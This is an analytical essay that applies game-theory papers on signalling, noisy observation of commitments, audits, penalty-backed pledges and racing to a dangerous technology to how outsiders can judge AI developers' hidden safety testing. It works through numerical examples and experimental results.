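In the first round, nearly all highly skilled players chose good grades in both versions. By the last round with the informative test, 9 of 16 chose bad grades and gave up the bonus. Their choices differed significantly between the two versions in the last three rounds. But medium players also chose fewer good grades when the test was informative, and in that version the difference between them and the highly skilled players was not statistically significant at the usual level. A highly skilled player gained by being the first to choose a bad grade only if at least seven of the eight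 medium players chose good ones, which happened in 18 of 48 rounds.

When the test was informative, grades alone were almost useless for recognising highly skilled players. In the last three rounds, 27% of players with good grades were highly skilled, compared with 23% of those with bad grades. When the test was a coin toss, the figures were 31% and 5%. Grades were still useful when combined with the result of the informative test. Of the players who passed with bad grades, roughly 64% would have been highly skilled, compared with 43% of those who passed with good grades. The computer made these comparisons automatically, so the experiment did not test whether human observers would make them.

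### Friendly words before an arms race

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) comes closest to the claim that the most averse actors are hard to recognise. It describes an equilibrium in which the states most and least averse to arming send the same message, and only those in between reveal themselves.

Two states decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of arming but not the other's. Suppose this cost, which may be financial, political or moral, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A state that stays unarmed while the other arms loses 200, and a state that arms alone gains 0.37 minus its cost. If neither arms, both get zero. These figures are illustrative, but they satisfy Baliga and Sjöström's equations.

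Only states with a cost below 0.37, fewer than four in a thousand, prefer to arm whatever the other side does. All the others would like both sides to stay unarmed. Yet if the states cannot communicate, every state arms. The few that are certain to arm create enough danger to make arming worthwhile for states with costs up to about 1.1. This raises the chance that the other side arms to 1.1%, so states with costs up to 2.6 arm as well, then those up to 5.5, and so on until all of them arm.

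Now let each state first send a free message, Dove or Hawk. The obvious arrangement would be for states above some cost to say Dove and for those below it to say Hawk. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race is then still certain. The equilibrium that avoids it has three groups:

| Cost of arming | Share of states | Message | After two Dove messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 5% | Dove | Arms |
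| 5 to 11.5 | 6.5% | Hawk | Does not arise |
| Above 11.5 | 88.5% | Dove | Stays unarmed |

If both say Hawk, neither arms. If one says Dove and the other Hawk, both arm.

The toughest states say Dove because they want an unarmed rival to take advantage of. A Dove message gives them an 88.5% chance of facing one, compared with 6.5% for a Hawk message. The most peaceful states also say Dove, because they dislike arming so much that they will accept a small risk of betrayal to avoid it. The fairly tough states care most about matching their rival's choice. If such a state said Dove, it would have to either arm against mostly peaceful rivals or accept what it considers too high a risk of losing 200. By saying Hawk, it finds out exactly what its rival will do.

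A Dove message cannot help an observer tell the most peaceful states from the toughest, since both always send it. It slightly raises the probability that the sender is one of the toughest, from 5% to 5.3%, because it rules out the fairly tough states. Ruling them out also makes peace possible. After two Dove messages, arming is worthwhile only for states with costs below about 11, and no remaining state has a cost between 5 and 11.5. This gap stops fear from spreading from one state to the next, and about 79% of pairs remain unarmed.

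Baliga and Sjöström prove that, under their assumptions about how costs vary, such an equilibrium exists when the gain from arming alone is small enough, and that the chance of an arms race approaches zero as this gain does. They don't claim that states must play it. In some other equilibria everyone ignores the messages, and in another, which has the same three groups, peace holds only about half the time.

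They compare Nazi Germany to a tough state that sends a Dove message, because in 1935 it agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of Britain's and later broke the agreement. Britain's proposal of a "naval holiday" for 1913 resembles a sincere Dove message. Ronald Reagan's early hostility to the Soviet Union, followed by successful arms control talks, resembles a Hawk message from a fairly tough state. These are illustrations rather than tests, since nobody can observe how averse the leaders were to arming.

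Free messages can also hide differences among sincere actors. In *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values*, Heller and Kuzmics (2021) study players who want to coordinate but may prefer different outcomes, like two pedestrians deciding which way to pass each other. They consider equilibria that would survive if the players could talk again and agree on something better for both. In these equilibria, players reveal which outcome they prefer but not how strongly, so a pedestrian with a slight preference for the left sends the same message as one with a strong preference for it. Their main result does not cover the arms race, in which both states do best if neither arms but staying unarmed is the riskier choice.

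### Further observations that would help

When very averse developers almost always show restraint, an observer needs to see them under stronger temptation to tell them apart. On the logistic curve, raising the temptation by 3.9 units would reduce one very averse developer's probability of restraint from 98% to 50%. Another developer, one unit more averse, would still show restraint 73% of the time. The same increase would reduce the probability from 50% to 2% for a less averse developer. A few decisions under strong temptation can therefore reveal more about how averse the most averse developers are than many decisions under weak temptation.

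If very averse developers choose the same delay as moderately averse ones, an offer of payment can still distinguish them. Suppose a customer whose opinion has no other value to a developer offers it 0.4 for each extra month of testing. A very averse developer would accept, because each month costs it 0.33, while a moderately averse one would refuse, because its cost is 0.5.

A player who defects from fear of exploitation will behave differently once that fear is gone. If the partner moves first and has already cooperated, a player with β = 0.6 cooperates, because cooperating is worth 3 to them and defecting only 2, while a selfish player defects and takes the 5. This identifies the inequality-averse players but does not show which of them dislikes being behind more.

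The ultimatum game can identify the most averse actors. One person proposes how to divide $10, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. As *Distribution* explains, a responder with α = 0.5 rejects any offer below $2.50. By the same calculation, the minimum is $3.33 for α = 1 and $4.44 for α = 4, while a selfish responder accepts any positive amount. Of the three types in the prisoner's dilemma, only the most averse would reject $4.

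An observer can identify a countersignaller by watching how it behaves towards people who know nothing else about it. The best applicants would mention their grades to an employer who did not ask for references. Similarly, a developer that relies on its reputation at home might sign a safety pledge in a country where nobody knows it, whereas an unconcerned developer would be no more willing to bind itself there than at home. A more demanding gesture can also help. Feltovich and colleagues point out that once a signal becomes too demanding for middling types, the best types can no longer stand out by omitting it and have to send it.

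In the arms race, the decision to build weapons eventually separates the most peaceful states from the toughest, but by then a peaceful state may already have lost 200. Requiring a sacrifice to send the Dove message would help sooner. If each state has to give up 1 to send it, there is an equilibrium in which about 99% of states do so and about 98% of pairs remain unarmed. The toughest states do not send it, because an unarmed rival is worth at most 0.37 to them. Such a small sacrifice is informative only because a state gains very little from being the only one to arm. If that gain were 40, like the value of dominance in the example based on Patell and Guest's model, the sacrifice would have to be at least 24, and even then only about 36% of pairs would remain unarmed.

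## What can others infer when a safety investment is hidden?

In the arms race, each state could see whether its rival had made the sacrifice. A safety investment is harder to see because a developer does most of its testing in private. Its rival may receive no report about the testing, or one that could be wrong. Or it may see only signs that tend to accompany testing, such as a late release, an audit or a published test result.

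Suppose a developer chooses between Safe, which means paying for thorough testing, and Cut, which means skipping most of it. Its rival then decides whether to restrain itself or race. The developer's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Cut | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

Testing (Safe) lowers the developer's payoff by 1 whatever the rival does, and the rival's restraint raises it by 2. The rival prefers restraint if the developer chooses Safe and racing if it chooses Cut. If the rival can see the choice, the developer gets 5 from Safe and 4 from Cut, so it chooses Safe even if it doesn't mind causing an accident. If the rival can't see the choice, the developer chooses Cut and the rival races.

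### A report that is nearly always right

Now suppose that, rather than seeing the choice, the rival receives a report, "Safe" or "Cut", that is wrong 5% of the time. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in observing a first move eliminates the advantage of moving first.

To see why, suppose the rival is certain that the developer chooses Safe. It will treat a "Cut" report as an error and restrain itself anyway. The developer can then choose Cut and get 6, so the rival's belief was wrong. If the rival is instead certain that the developer chooses Cut, it will treat a "Safe" report as an error and race. Testing would then be wasted, so the developer chooses Cut and gets 4. The only pure equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises, is therefore for the developer to choose Cut and the rival to race, even if the report is wrong only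 once in a million times.

With a 5% error, a "Safe" report has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19, which would persuade almost anyone who was in doubt. But a rival that is certain of Cut starts with odds of zero on Safe, so its odds are still zero after the report.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomisation. If players can randomise, his game also has an equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation when the noise is small. In the example, the developer chooses Safe 95% of the time. The rival always restrains itself after a "Safe" report and 44% of the time after a "Cut" report.

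Of 2,000 hypothetical developers in this position, 1,900 choose Safe, and 95 of them are mistakenly reported as "Cut". The other 100 choose Cut, and 95 of them are correctly reported. A "Cut" report is therefore as likely to be wrong as right, and the rival is indifferent between its two responses. The developer is also indifferent, because choosing Safe raises the chance that the rival restrains itself from 47% to 97%, which adds exactly as much to the developer's payoff as testing subtracts, namely 1. It gets about 4.94 with either choice, nearly as much as with perfect observation.

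If the error is ε, the developer chooses Safe with probability 1 − ε, and after a "Cut" report the rival restrains itself with probability

(1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε)

This falls to zero when the error reaches 25%, where the developer still gets 4.5. Above 25% the equilibrium disappears and the developer's payoff drops at once to 4. Even if the rival believed every report, choosing Safe would raise the chance of restraint by less than 50 percentage points, which is worth less than the cost of testing.

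For smaller errors, theorists disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens propose a selection theory that favours the equilibrium in which the developer usually chooses Safe. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, point out that the pure equilibrium is strict, meaning that each player would lose by doing anything else, whereas players who randomise are indifferent between the actions they mix. Common tests for choosing among equilibria favour strict ones. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend the reply to games with many players. They show that, except for special combinations of payoffs, at least one outcome of the game without noise survives when a little noise is added. But this doesn't show that players will reach that outcome.

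Experimental evidence supports van Damme and Hurkens. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) gave students at Humboldt University a game with the same incentives as the one above. In the main sessions, 20 leaders at each error rate played five rounds, meeting a different follower each time. With a 1% error rate, 13 of the 20 leaders chose the equivalent of Safe in the first round and 19 did so in the fifth. With a 10% error rate, the number rose from 7 to 14. In a longer session with the same 10% error rate, it rose from 3 of 11 in the first round to 9 of 11 in the tenth. Inexperienced leaders facing a 10% error rate behaved somewhat as Bagwell's argument suggests, but they did so less as they gained experience.

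The followers' behaviour explains why: they seem simply to have believed the reports, as Huck and Müller also conclude. They ignored a favourable report in only 16 of 212 cases. They ignored an unfavourable one roughly one time in seven, by a count of the published rounds, although the mixed equilibrium implies a rate of 38% or 49%, depending on the error rate. In the developer's game, if the rival believes every report and the error rate is 5%, Safe is worth 4.9 and Cut only 4.1, so the developer has a clear reason to test. This is encouraging for noisy reports, though the players were students with only a few marks at stake.

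### What doubt about preferences adds

Maggi (1999), in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, reconsidered the problem for a leader that also has private information. A rival that knows a developer's preferences can work out the developer's choice without reading a noisy report of it, unless the developer randomises. If the rival is uncertain about those preferences, it can't work out the choice this way, so it can learn something from the report.

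Suppose 20% of developers are so averse to causing an accident that they choose Safe even when nobody can see it. The rest are unconcerned and have the payoffs in the table. If all the unconcerned developers chose Cut, a "Safe" report would raise the probability that a developer had chosen Safe from 20% to 83%, so the rival would restrain itself after seeing one. But then an unconcerned developer would get 4.9 from Safe and 4.1 from Cut. It would prefer Safe, so Bagwell's pessimistic outcome is no longer an equilibrium.

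In the remaining equilibrium, unconcerned developers choose Safe about 94% of the time. With the averse developers included, 95% of all choices are again Safe, and the rival responds to reports as before. When the error rate is below 25%, the pessimistic outcome disappears whenever averse developers are more common than errors, so at a 5% error rate, six averse developers in a hundred would be enough. But if more than 95% of developers were averse, the rival would restrain itself whatever the report, and every unconcerned developer would choose Cut.

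Doubt about preferences therefore makes the report useful for judging what a developer did. It does much less for judging why. The next table keeps the share of averse developers at 20% and changes only the accuracy of the report:

| Error in the report | Unconcerned developers choosing Safe | Chance of aversion after "Safe" | Chance of aversion after "Cut" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 20% | Does not arise |
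| 5% | 94% | 21% | 11% |
| 20% | 75% | 24% | 13% |
| 30% | 0% | 37% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% | 20% | 20% |

With a perfect report, concerned and unconcerned developers all test, so the rival learns nothing about their preferences. With a 30% error rate, a "Safe" report is much less reliable, but it shifts the rival's estimate of the developer's aversion more, because unconcerned developers no longer find it worthwhile to imitate concerned ones. The rival still races, since a 37% chance that the developer chose Safe isn't enough to make it hold back. Better monitoring can therefore increase testing while making it harder to tell who would have tested anyway.

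A report with a 50% error rate gives the rival no information, so the rival relies on its prior and restrains itself only if it thinks at least half of developers are averse. Whatever the rival decides, averse developers test and unconcerned ones do not, so the hidden choice fully separates the two types. Thorough testing that a developer thought nobody would ever see is therefore very strong evidence of its preferences if a leak or an accident investigation later uncovers it. But once developers expect such investigations, unconcerned ones have a reason to prepare for them.

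Doubt about a leader's preferences is different from doubt about its ability to bind itself. In Kreps and Wilson's model, competitors fear that the store enjoys fighting. In Adolph and Wolfstetter's model, the store has ordinary preferences but may be able to bind itself in advance to a plan for every market, and competitors receive a slightly noisy report of that plan. In the resulting equilibrium, every competitor enters and the store never fights.

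Their proof starts from the last market in which the bound store plans to fight. No fights follow, so a store that isn't bound has no reputation to protect and gives in there. It has copied the bound store in all earlier markets, so the competitor can't tell which kind of store it faces, and enters. The bound store would therefore have done better to plan to give in as well, so there can be no last planned fight, and therefore none at all. The noisy report doesn't help, because competitors work out the plan and dismiss any report that contradicts it. Adolph and Wolfstetter exclude plans that randomise, which van Damme and Hurkens relied on. Still, their result suggests that noisy reports will help developers more if some of them want to test than if some are merely able to bind themselves to testing.

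### Late releases and published results

A rival that sees only a correlate of testing, such as a late release, has a noisy signal of whether a developer tested, and the errors may be mostly in one direction. Suppose developers that test release late 90% of the time, and developers that don't test release late 30% of the time. If the rival restrains itself whenever a release is late, testing raises the chance of restraint by 60 percentage points. That increase is worth 1.2 to the developer, more than the 1 it loses by testing. If developers that don't test release late 50% of the time instead, testing raises the chance of restraint by only 40 percentage points, which is worth 0.8, so an unconcerned developer would not test.

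An outsider can use a late release as evidence of safety testing only if they know how often untested systems are also late. A developer can skip testing and hold a finished system back for a few months, which is worthwhile if waiting costs less than testing. An outsider who sees only the release date can't distinguish this delay from one caused by testing.

Published test results are harder to produce than a delay, but AI tools have made some kinds of document easier to imitate. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models job applicants who can write an application with or without an AI tool. The employer sees the application but not whether the applicant used the tool. Weaker applicants save more effort by using it, so they start using it for less demanding applications than stronger applicants do.

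This can make a longer application weaker evidence than a shorter one. Suppose a page written by hand costs a strong applicant 2 and a weak one 3. For a fee of 4, the tool reduces these costs to 0.8 and 1. It is worthwhile for the weak applicant from two pages onwards, and for the strong one from about three and a third. A two-page application costs the weak applicant 6 and the strong one 4, a difference of 2. The difference then shrinks, because each extra page costs the weak applicant 1 with the tool and the strong one 2 by hand. It grows again once both use the tool, but only returns to 2 at ten pages.

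If half the applicants are strong, and being taken for strong is worth 14 more than being taken for weak, there is an equilibrium in which everyone submits two pages. A strong applicant then gets 7 − 4 = 3. Proving itself strong would take more than ten pages and leave it with less than 14 − 12 = 2. So the employer learns nothing, even though writing is easier for strong applicants at every length.

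Vaccari contrasts such documents with hard evidence, such as a supervised work trial, in which AI can't easily replace the applicant. If completing the trial would cost a weak applicant 14, the trial alone separates weak applicants from strong ones. But if a shorter trial costs a weak applicant only 4, then 40% of weak applicants still submit the same two pages and complete the same trial as the strong ones, so the employer can be only 71% sure that such an applicant is strong. Vaccari also finds that requiring more verification can reduce what employers learn, because the company selling the tool may respond by designing and pricing it for weak applicants instead of strong ones.

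A developer's written account of its safety work resembles the application, and a test that outsiders run on the system resembles the supervised trial. The comparison is imperfect because Vaccari's applicants can't change their ability, while a developer can make its system safer. But it suggests that a regulator should care more about how easily a careless developer could have written a safety report than about the report's length. Outsiders who run the test also have to verify that the system they examine is the one the developer will release.

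### Signals that are hard to fake

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) takes a broader view, covering all the ways developers can express to one another, regulators and the public that their technology and development process are likely to benefit society. Some of these beneficence signals are deliberate, such as a statement of ethical principles, while others are by-products of ordinary business. Both kinds are informative only if they reliably accompany good conduct. A statement of principles may give outsiders no information about what the company will do, even if the staff who wrote it are sincere.

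Since nobody can detect intentions directly, Rosenstock recommends looking for signals that are hard to fake. A gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator shows that it would be hard to catch, because a weak gazelle can't jump like that. Bright colours are less reliable, since harmless frogs can copy the colours of poisonous ones. A signal that can be faked can still be informative if faking it would take more money or effort than it is worth, as with education in Spence's model of the job market.

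A reliable signal can become less reliable once it brings rewards. This is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." A developer can improve its score on a popular safety test without making its system much safer. It can also publish a good score and leave out poor results on related tests, which misleads people without telling them anything false. To guard against this, outsiders need to know which tests the developer ran as well as the scores it reported. Rosenstock doubts that demanding more disclosure is enough, because a lot of true information can be less useful than a little of the right kind.

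The paper presents a conceptual framework and doesn't measure how well any particular signal predicts developers' conduct. Its most practical suggestion is to use several different measures, since a developer will find it harder to tailor its behaviour to all of them than to one.

### Audits

An auditor can inspect the testing directly but may still make mistakes. Suppose a regulator's audits are wrong 5% of the time, and it wants to penalise developers that choose Cut. If the threat works and every developer chooses Safe, any audit that a developer fails must be wrong. A regulator that realises this will be tempted to overlook failed audits, and developers that expect this will choose Cut. This is Bagwell's argument again, with an auditor's report in place of the rival's observation.

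A regulator can avoid the problem by binding itself in advance to act on every failed audit, although it will then wrongly penalise one careful developer in twenty. Earlier theorists had found that evaluators in general gain nothing by committing in advance to how they will treat an agent's evidence when what the agent wants doesn't depend on its type. *The Importance of Commitment Power in Games with Imperfect Evidence* (Silva, 2020) shows that this result depends on their implicit assumption that the evidence is perfectly accurate.

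Checking also takes time and money. *The Fragility of Commitment* reports that in many standard models of competing firms, even a small cost of observing the leader's action reduces equilibrium payoffs to what they would be if the action were unobservable. A follower that is certain of the leader's choice won't pay to confirm it, and the leader takes advantage of this. The article also finds that commitment regains its value when players are less than fully rational, which fits the behaviour of Huck and Müller's students.

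Randomisation can help here too. Suppose the rival in the developer's game can give up 0.1 of its payoff to learn what the developer chose. There is an equilibrium in which the developer chooses Safe 90% of the time, and the rival checks half the time and otherwise restrains itself without checking. A developer that chooses Cut gets 4 when the rival checks and 6 when it doesn't, an average of 5, the same as it gets from Safe. The possibility of a check therefore preserves the whole value of being able to commit. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) finds an equilibrium with the same property in contests where the second mover chooses how much payoff to give up for more precise information.

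These examples treat the auditor as someone the developer can't influence. But a developer may choose its own auditor, decide which records the auditor sees, or test thoroughly only when it expects a visit. An outsider who relies on the audit has to verify the auditor's access and independence, which may be nearly as hard to observe as the testing.

### Making the hidden investment worthwhile

Outsiders may not need to see the testing if they can see that the developer has a strong reason to do it. Suppose testing costs 4 and reduces the chance of an accident from 30% to 10%. An unconcerned developer would lose 10 in an accident, so testing saves it only 2 on average, and it doesn't test. If it signs contracts that oblige it to pay customers another 20 after an accident, testing saves it 6, which is more than the cost of testing. Anyone who reads the contracts can then infer that it tests.

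The reasoning comes from work on prices. *Private Information and the Commitment Value of Unobservable Investment* (Brighi and D'Amato, 2018) describes In and Wright's 2017 finding that a firm can use a low price to convince a potential competitor that it has made an investment the competitor can't see. The low price means the firm has to produce more, which makes investing in lower production costs worthwhile. The competitor understands this and stays out of the market.

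Brighi and D'Amato ask what happens if the competitor is also unsure of the firm's type. An efficient firm already has low costs and gains nothing by investing, while an inefficient one can reduce its costs by investing. The competitor wants to enter only against an inefficient firm that hasn't invested enough. If some low price could persuade the competitor that an inefficient firm had invested, the efficient firm would want to charge that price too, and the price would no longer reveal the firm's type. So in equilibrium, a price that reveals the firm's type can't also deter entry by serving as evidence of a hidden investment.

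When both types of firm charge the same price, investment deters entry more effectively. Suppose the competitor would lose 4 by entering against an efficient firm, and would gain 8 against an inefficient one, minus 1 for each unit that firm had invested. If the competitor knew the firm was inefficient, 8 units of investment would be needed to keep it out. If it thinks the two types are equally likely, 4 units are enough, because the possible gain and the possible loss are then both 4. Brighi and D'Amato consider this same-price equilibrium the more likely kind. Their model has only two types and excludes randomisation.

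A developer whose system is safe by design is like the efficient firm, since it would gain little from further testing. If it offers the same compensation contracts as a developer whose system needs testing, customers can't tell the two apart but may have reason to trust either. Customers learn something about safety from the contracts, but not how much each developer fears an accident. In *Strategic Effects of Investment and Private Information* (2017), Brighi and D'Amato had already found that investment can lose its value as a commitment when it also signals a firm's costs.

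Outsiders must verify that a developer signing this kind of contract could pay after a serious accident and that nobody else would pay on its behalf. The developer could sign through a subsidiary with few assets. It could also buy insurance, which would remove most of its reason to test unless the insurer based the premium on how much the developer tested.

### Pledges with penalties

A developer can also promise to test and agree to a penalty if it breaks the promise. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) study such pledges in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, using a model of two developers racing for a large prize. In each round, a developer can follow safety precautions at a cost, or skip them and advance faster (1.5 times as fast in the main example). If the winner has skipped precautions, it may lose everything in a disaster.

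When the probability of disaster is below 33%, the developers get the highest payoffs, individually and together, by skipping precautions. When it is above 78%, they do best by taking them. Between these figures, both would be better off if both took precautions, but each has an incentive to skip them. Penalising all unsafe behaviour would help in this middle range, but it would also slow development when the risk is low, and a regulator may not know the risk in advance. Han and colleagues base these judgements only on the developers' payoffs, so a one-in-four chance of disaster would look much less acceptable if the disaster also harmed other people.

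Under the proposal, two developers can agree beforehand to be careful, and only a developer that breaks the agreement suffers a penalty, which slows its progress. Developers that refuse to sign can take risks without punishment, but their partners will usually take risks too, because the developers that do best in the middle range are careful only with a partner that has signed. Strategies spread through the population as developers copy more successful ones.

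Han and colleagues find that signing and punishing violations becomes the most common strategy in the lower part of the middle range, while open risk-taking prevails when the risk is low. Results are similar when an institution, rather than the other developer, punishes violations. If punishing harms the punisher as much as it harms the violator, however, some developers sign and then cheat.

The model does not solve the problem of hidden investment, since a developer or institution can punish only violations it detects. Less accurate detection also requires a larger penalty. In the earlier game, suppose a developer that has promised Safe pays a fine whenever the report is "Cut", and the rival trusts the promise and always restrains itself. Breaking the promise gains the developer an extra 1 before any fine. With a 5% error, choosing Cut makes the developer 90 percentage points more likely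 to be fined, so a fine slightly above 1.11 deters this. With a 30% error, the fine must exceed 2.5.

That larger fine makes the rival's trust reasonable even though the report is too inaccurate to support testing through reputation alone. A developer that keeps its promise will also pay the fine 30% of the time, losing 0.75 on average, but it still gets more than the 4 it would get without a promise. Once the error exceeds one third, the undeserved fines cost more than the rival's trust is worth, and even a careful developer will refuse to sign. Penalties can therefore make up for only some inaccuracy in monitoring. When they do, both types sign and test, as with Patell and Guest's penalty for a state that breaks its promise.

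Outsiders have to check the terms of a pledge as well as the developer's conduct. A developer can promise precautions it would have taken anyway, or define them so loosely that no report could show a violation. Refusing to sign also doesn't prove that a developer is careless. In Han and colleagues' model, when the risk of disaster is very high, the strategy that prevails is to refuse the agreement but follow the precautions anyway, because careful developers then don't need a penalty to stay careful.

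## Who stops first in a race when stopping is seen late?

A developer can stop building more powerful systems in private, and its rival may not find out for months. Until then the rival keeps racing, so the developer that stopped falls behind and the danger remains. Each therefore wants the other to stop first. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask how far two firms in this position will push a dangerous technology, and how that depends on how quickly each learns that the other has stopped and how much each trusts the other.

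In the model, each firm improves its technology at the same speed until it stops, and a firm that has stopped can never resume. A firm earns more the more advanced its own technology is, and less the more advanced its rival's is. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' profits. Only developing the technology creates this risk, not using it, so once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built. The firms dislike a disaster only because it would end their profits.

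### If each firm sees the other stop

Suppose first that each firm sees immediately when the other stops. For a firm whose rival has stopped, a little more development raises its profits by some percentage but exposes all its future profits to disaster. It should stop once

growth rate of profit from its own progress ≤ hazard rate

The hazard rate measures how likely a disaster is at each moment. For example, if a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50% a year, it should stop when the hazard rate reaches 0.5 a year. At that point either firm can end the race by stopping, because the other will see this and stop too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither firm goes past this threshold in any equilibrium.

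Competition still moves the threshold. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms compete for shares of a growing market. If we measure time in years, the hazard rate starts at 0.2 and rises by about half each year. A firm whose rival was stuck at the starting point would stop after 1.9 years. Two firms that are level may continue for 3.5 years, as they do in the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh compute.

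### If news travels slowly

Now suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. The average delay is 1/ω, where ω is the news rate. The news is never false, but the firm learns only that its rival has stopped, not when. A firm that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing.

The main numerical example has four other figures, which we can again read as annual rates:

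- Firms discount future profits at r = 0.1.
- The hazard rate is λ = 1, so a race that continues lasts a year on average before disaster strikes.
- A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of α = 0.5.
- Its rival's progress lowers its profit at a rate of β = 0.25.

Since λ is greater than α, the race has already passed the threshold, and both firms would stop at once if each could immediately see whether the other had stopped. Each would then have a safe future worth 1/r, or 10 times its present annual profit. If both race forever, each gets 1/(r + λ − α + β), or 1.18 times that profit. A firm that stops while its rival never does gets 1/(r + λ + β), or 0.74 times that profit.

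A firm that stops first, against a rival that will stop when it hears the news, gets

0.74 + 9.26 × ω/(ω + 1.35)

Here 9.26 is the difference in value between a safe future and an unreciprocated stop. The fraction reduces it to allow for the chance of a disaster before the news arrives, and for the profits the firm loses while it waits. The total equals 1.18, the value of racing forever, when ω is 1/15. In general, the two are equal at ω = rα/(λ − α + β). Below that rate, no firm gains by stopping while its rival races, so it is an equilibrium for both to race forever, which makes disaster certain. Both firms stopping at once is also an equilibrium, so disaster is not inevitable when news is slow.

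At a news rate of 1/15, the news takes fifteen years to arrive on average, while the race lasts one year on average. The news has only a one in sixteen chance of arriving before the disaster, yet stopping first is as good as racing because a safe future is worth so much more than a race. A more dangerous technology makes restraint easier still. If λ were 2, an average delay of 34 years would be short enough for stopping first to be at least as good as racing.

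### How far the race overshoots

When news arrives faster, the race in this example ends in finite time in every equilibrium, though perhaps not immediately. Each firm would rather stop second, because the firm that stops second can keep advancing until it hears that its rival has stopped. The result is a war of attrition in which both firms continue at a loss, each hoping the other will stop first.

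The firm that stops second gains only the progress it makes while the news is on its way, so this gain shrinks in proportion to 1/ω. Continuing the race reduces the value of both firms at a rate that doesn't shrink, so neither firm will hold out for long when the gain is small. Fudenberg and Koh show that the expected overshoot also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/ω. With the figures above, their formula limits the overshoot to about 15 days if news takes a day on average, and to 7.5 days if it takes half a day. The formula gives no limit once the average delay exceeds about 20 days, although the race still ends.

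### If the rival might never stop

So far each firm has known that its rival will respond sensibly to news. Now suppose that some firms never stop, whatever they hear. These committed racers play the same part as Kreps and Wilson's store that enjoys fighting. The others, whom Fudenberg and Koh call rational, have the payoffs described above. If *p* is the probability that a rival is rational, the odds are

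ℓ = *p*/(1 − *p*)

Let ω be 0.5, an average delay of two years. A firm's payoff then depends on its own plan and on its rival:

| What the firm does | Rational rival | Committed racer |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at the same time as a rational rival would | 10 | 0.74 |
| Keeps racing until it hears that a rational rival has stopped | 5.45 | 1.18 |
| Stops first, while a rational rival races until it hears | 3.24 | 0.74 |
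| Races forever, as its rival does | 1.18 | 1.18 |

Whether it stops first or at the agreed time, a firm that stops against a committed racer loses 1.18 − 0.74 = 0.44.

If rational firms expect one another to stop together on a known date, a firm may be tempted to keep racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. Stopping on time is worth 4.55 more than waiting if the rival is rational, and 0.44 less if it is not. Stopping is therefore the better choice if the odds that the rival is rational are at least 0.44/4.55 = 0.096, a probability of about 9%. If everyone expects the race to continue, a firm has to stop first, which gains it only 2.07 against a rational rival, so the odds must be at least 0.21, a probability of about 17%.

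Below 9%, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may all stop at once or all race forever, depending on what they expect of each other. Above 17%, no equilibrium has rational firms racing forever with certainty, but two rational firms may still do so with probability at most (0.21/ℓ)², which is about 4% when the odds ℓ are even.

These requirements are low because the technology is so dangerous that racing has little value. With a hazard rate of 0.6, racing forever would be worth 2.22, and a firm would stop first only if it thought its rival was at least 38% likely to be rational. The example violates Fudenberg and Koh's condition that r should exceed α − β, but the payoffs remain finite and the calculations above do not depend on that condition.

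### Why faster news can prolong the race

Faster news helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. It also helps a firm that wants proof before it stops, because the proof arrives sooner and the firm races for less time. As news gets faster, stopping first therefore becomes easier, but stopping together becomes harder to sustain.

Suppose the odds that a rival is rational are 0.09, a probability of about 8%. With an average delay of three years, rational firms can agree to stop together, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. With a delay of one year, they can't agree to stop together, because each would prefer to race until it had proof. Stopping first is still too risky, so both race until disaster strikes. With a delay of three months, stopping first is worthwhile and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. The changes occur at average delays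 of about 28 months (ω = 0.43) and 7 months (ω = 1.79).

Even then the firms can't stop together, because each would wait for the other. One has to stop first, and they may fail to settle which. At these odds, there is up to a 30% chance that two rational firms race forever, even if each learns immediately when the other stops. If the probability that a rival is rational is below about 5%, better news of the rival's stopping doesn't help.

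In this example, faster news can turn an equilibrium in which rational firms stop into certain disaster, but only if the firms give each other between a 7% and a 12% chance of being rational. At those odds, committed racers would keep most races going anyway. With a hazard rate of 0.6, however, the range is roughly 34% to 42%, and an agreement would matter much more.

In *Import AI 468*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, draws the lesson "trust, but verify" from the model and compares it with nuclear arms control (Clark, 2026). He argues that a slowdown will require companies to share information about their progress, and tools for checking it. The model supports this if checking is fast enough. A regulator that could reduce the delay only from three years to one might do better if it also helped the firms commit to a common stopping date.

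### What a stop reveals, and what silence reveals

A committed racer never stops, so news of a stop proves that the rival is rational, but not that it dislikes harming others, because a rational firm in this model cares only about profit. A firm that stops second reveals even less about its concern for others, since any rational firm would stop once it heard the news.

The first stop can reveal more if some developers dislike causing a disaster. Suppose a disaster would cause one developer an additional loss of 10, in the same units of annual profit, and news again takes two years on average to arrive. If its rival is a committed racer, stopping won't prevent the disaster, so the developer still gives up only 0.44 by stopping. If the rival is rational, stopping first lowers the expected additional loss, after discounting, from 9.1 to 6.3. This developer will stop first if it thinks its rival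 is at least 8% likely to be rational, whereas an ordinary firm would stop first only if it thought the likelihood was at least 17%.

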